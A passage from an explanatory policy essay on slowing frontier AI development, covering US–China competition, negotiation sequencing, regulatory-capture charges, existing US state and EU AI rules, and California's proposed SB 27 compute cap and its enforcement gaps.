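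A lead is also worth less if China can steal the models. Lifland and colleagues say American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state's hackers. China could soon steal a superhuman system from a company that hurried to build it, whereas a company that slowed down and improved its security might end up further ahead. Their argument depends on companies using the time for security, but a cap on research computing would not by itself make them do so.

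The United States could also hold China back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as part of his answer to worries about China. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain development. The essay is still fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more so about international restraint.

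### Whether to negotiate first

President Trump rejects the idea that the country leading in AI should slow down. On 29 September he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He described a race with China that would have a winner and a loser. A week earlier, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to cooperate much. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, since America was leading.

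That question assumes that the leader can control what it builds, which is true of most technologies but may not hold for AI. If the danger comes from the system itself, building it first may protect nobody, and the leader has reason to bargain while it still has something to offer.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research before it negotiates, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the Americans are serious. His group estimates that a domestic slowdown can gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

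The order matters because negotiations take time. Westover fears that if companies wait for a clear sign of danger before they stop, governments will have too little time to reach an agreement. But pausing first gives up part of the US lead before China has promised anything. If China needs a year to catch up and talks fail after six months, the United States will lose about half its lead. Lifland accepts that loss because he thinks the safety work will take far longer than a year anyway. Amodei has less reason to take the risk because he thinks an extra year or two could achieve a lot.

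Governments would also find an agreement harder to check than companies would. A company is unlikely to tamper with the hardware in its data centres to deceive an auditor, but a state might, and it might also run secret data centres. Lifland and colleagues want engineers to start developing devices that could monitor how chips are used. Without these devices, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to reassure the other. The agreement could also end badly, because a country with a large stock of unused chips could advance very quickly once it left.

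The incident channel does none of this, but it gives officials from both countries a reason to talk about dangerous AI. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the channel. He also wants the United States to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation, so American negotiators would be asking for help from a country their government was trying to slow down.

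### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a small competitor can't. A limit on progress could also keep the leading companies ahead. If every company may use 15 percent of its computing power for research, a company with twice as many chips as its rival can still do twice as much research.

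David Sacks made this charge on the night of the endorsements, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. People on the opposite side share his suspicion. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the antitrust suit, told Huamani that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

The two-developer game is one reply to Sacks. Without a penalty, a developer does better by racing, so it can sincerely prefer a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down first. Its refusal doesn't prove anything about its motives, but a company that only wanted to look responsible could give the same excuse.

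The companies have also done part of what they were dared to do. Anthropic let in evaluators, delayed a training run and adopted a 14-day waiting period, all without a law requiring it. OpenAI stopped some of its training and shelved a model. These steps required some sacrifice, though much less than the rules Amodei wants the government to impose would.

The wording of a proposed rule is better evidence of motive than what executives say about it. A rule that covers only the largest developers is a poor way to keep out small ones. Safety cases carry more risk of regulatory capture because they are complicated and depend on the opinion of officials whom a large company can lobby.

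In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. But Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden some state laws, so Congress and the states have good reason to read the company's next draft closely.

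### What existing rules require

None of the main rules that developers face sets a limit on speed. Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came out on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no fine. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting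 responsibility for safety. The accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

State laws go further, but they mostly require openness. *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026) summarises the laws of New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the Illinois law. The EU powers in the table come from *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* by The Next Web (2026).

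| Rule | Start | Main requirements or powers | Limit on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | None |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
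| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
| European Union, AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines | None, though the Commission can keep a model off the market |

These laws could slow a developer indirectly. An audit might uncover a problem that takes weeks to fix, and the European Commission could delay a release by refusing access to a large market. But a developer whose product is off the market can still use it for research. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption leaves the Commission with no authority over tests of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

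The maximum fines vary widely. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of sales, which is large enough to affect a decision about a short delay.

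The US government might struggle to impose a speed limit without a new law. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no federal statute explicitly mentions training runs, capability caps or how companies divide their computing power. Officials could try to stretch emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, but nobody has used either to control how fast a technology develops. The Supreme Court has also recently interpreted the emergency powers narrowly.

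### A California bill that would limit pace

On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap research computing and impose a waiting period, though it leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. It would take effect on 1 April 2027 and cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that, quite optimistically, the bill might gain a year or so. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms of it are stronger evidence than their praise.

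Their main complaint is that the cap and the waiting period apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training methods have improved so much that a new model just below that threshold may outperform an older, larger one. A developer could therefore keep automating its research with new models that the rule doesn't cover. It could also benefit from research by startups, which could use its latest models without any wait.

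The bill would let the state fine a developer $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is more, for each violation and each day. The bill leaves this percentage blank, too. A fine of $1 million a day would be about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, so the company might treat it as an ordinary expense. A fine of one percent of annual revenue would be about $670 million a day, more than three times the company's daily revenue, and few developers would risk that for long.

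Detection is the weakest part. Independent checks of the companies' computing figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and the regulator could not audit them before then. Lifland and colleagues also worry that the rules would arrive too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of their group, gives May 2027, a month after the cap would start, as his median date for an AI system that can match the best human AI researchers.
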